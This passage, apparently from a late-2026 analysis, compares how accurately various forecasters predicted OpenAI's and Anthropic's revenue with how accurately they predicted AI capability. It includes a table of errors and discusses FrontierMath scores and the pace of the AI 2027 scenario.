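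The companies' revenue forecasts are accurate a few months ahead but not a year ahead. Late in 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of just over $13 billion for that year and Anthropic expected about $4.7 billion, according to the journalist Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*. Their actual revenues were $13.07 billion and $4.585 billion. OpenAI's target for 2026 was $30 billion, according to a leaked document, and it should beat that by about $5 billion if sales hold steady through December.

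Anthropic's forecast was much further off. The company reportedly expected at most fourfold growth, which would have brought in about $18.3 billion in 2026. It earned almost that much in the first half alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts third-quarter sales at another $17 billion. Lee had given an 80 percent chance that both companies would meet their targets, which was a good forecast but did not estimate how far they would exceed them.

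### Forecasting revenue and forecasting capability

A forecaster who is right about revenue can still be wrong about what the models can do, and the reverse:

| Forecaster | Revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, median | Half the true figure | Close on four of five tests, too low on cybersecurity |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Just over half the true figure | Too high on most tests |
| Cotra, for 2026 | Slightly too low | Too low on the length of tasks models can finish |
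| Superforecasters, for 2026 | Too low | Much too low on a hard coding test |
| *AI 2027* | Too low | Too fast, as of August 2026 |
| Todd, for 2026 | Probably too high | Much too low in mathematics |

Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Yet he overestimated revenue, and he correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If revenue followed capability closely, a forecaster who underestimated capability this much should have underestimated revenue too.

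*AI 2027* made the opposite pair of errors. Lifland and colleagues, from the group behind the scenario, found in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, even though the leading company's revenue was well ahead of it. By November, METR estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so capability may no longer be behind. Revenue did not reflect that change, since Anthropic's growth had slowed in the meantime.

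The survey's forecasters had much better data on test scores than on AI's effects in the world, which may explain why they predicted the scores more accurately. Revenue also depends on prices, rivals and how quickly firms adopt AI, and a forecaster can get all of these wrong while judging the technology correctly.

The next test of whether revenue can date milestones may come soon. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, its run rate will be about $230 billion at the end of that year. If both the forecast and the trend hold, a forecaster who didn't expect such an AI until a lab's run rate reached $10 trillion would be more than four years late.
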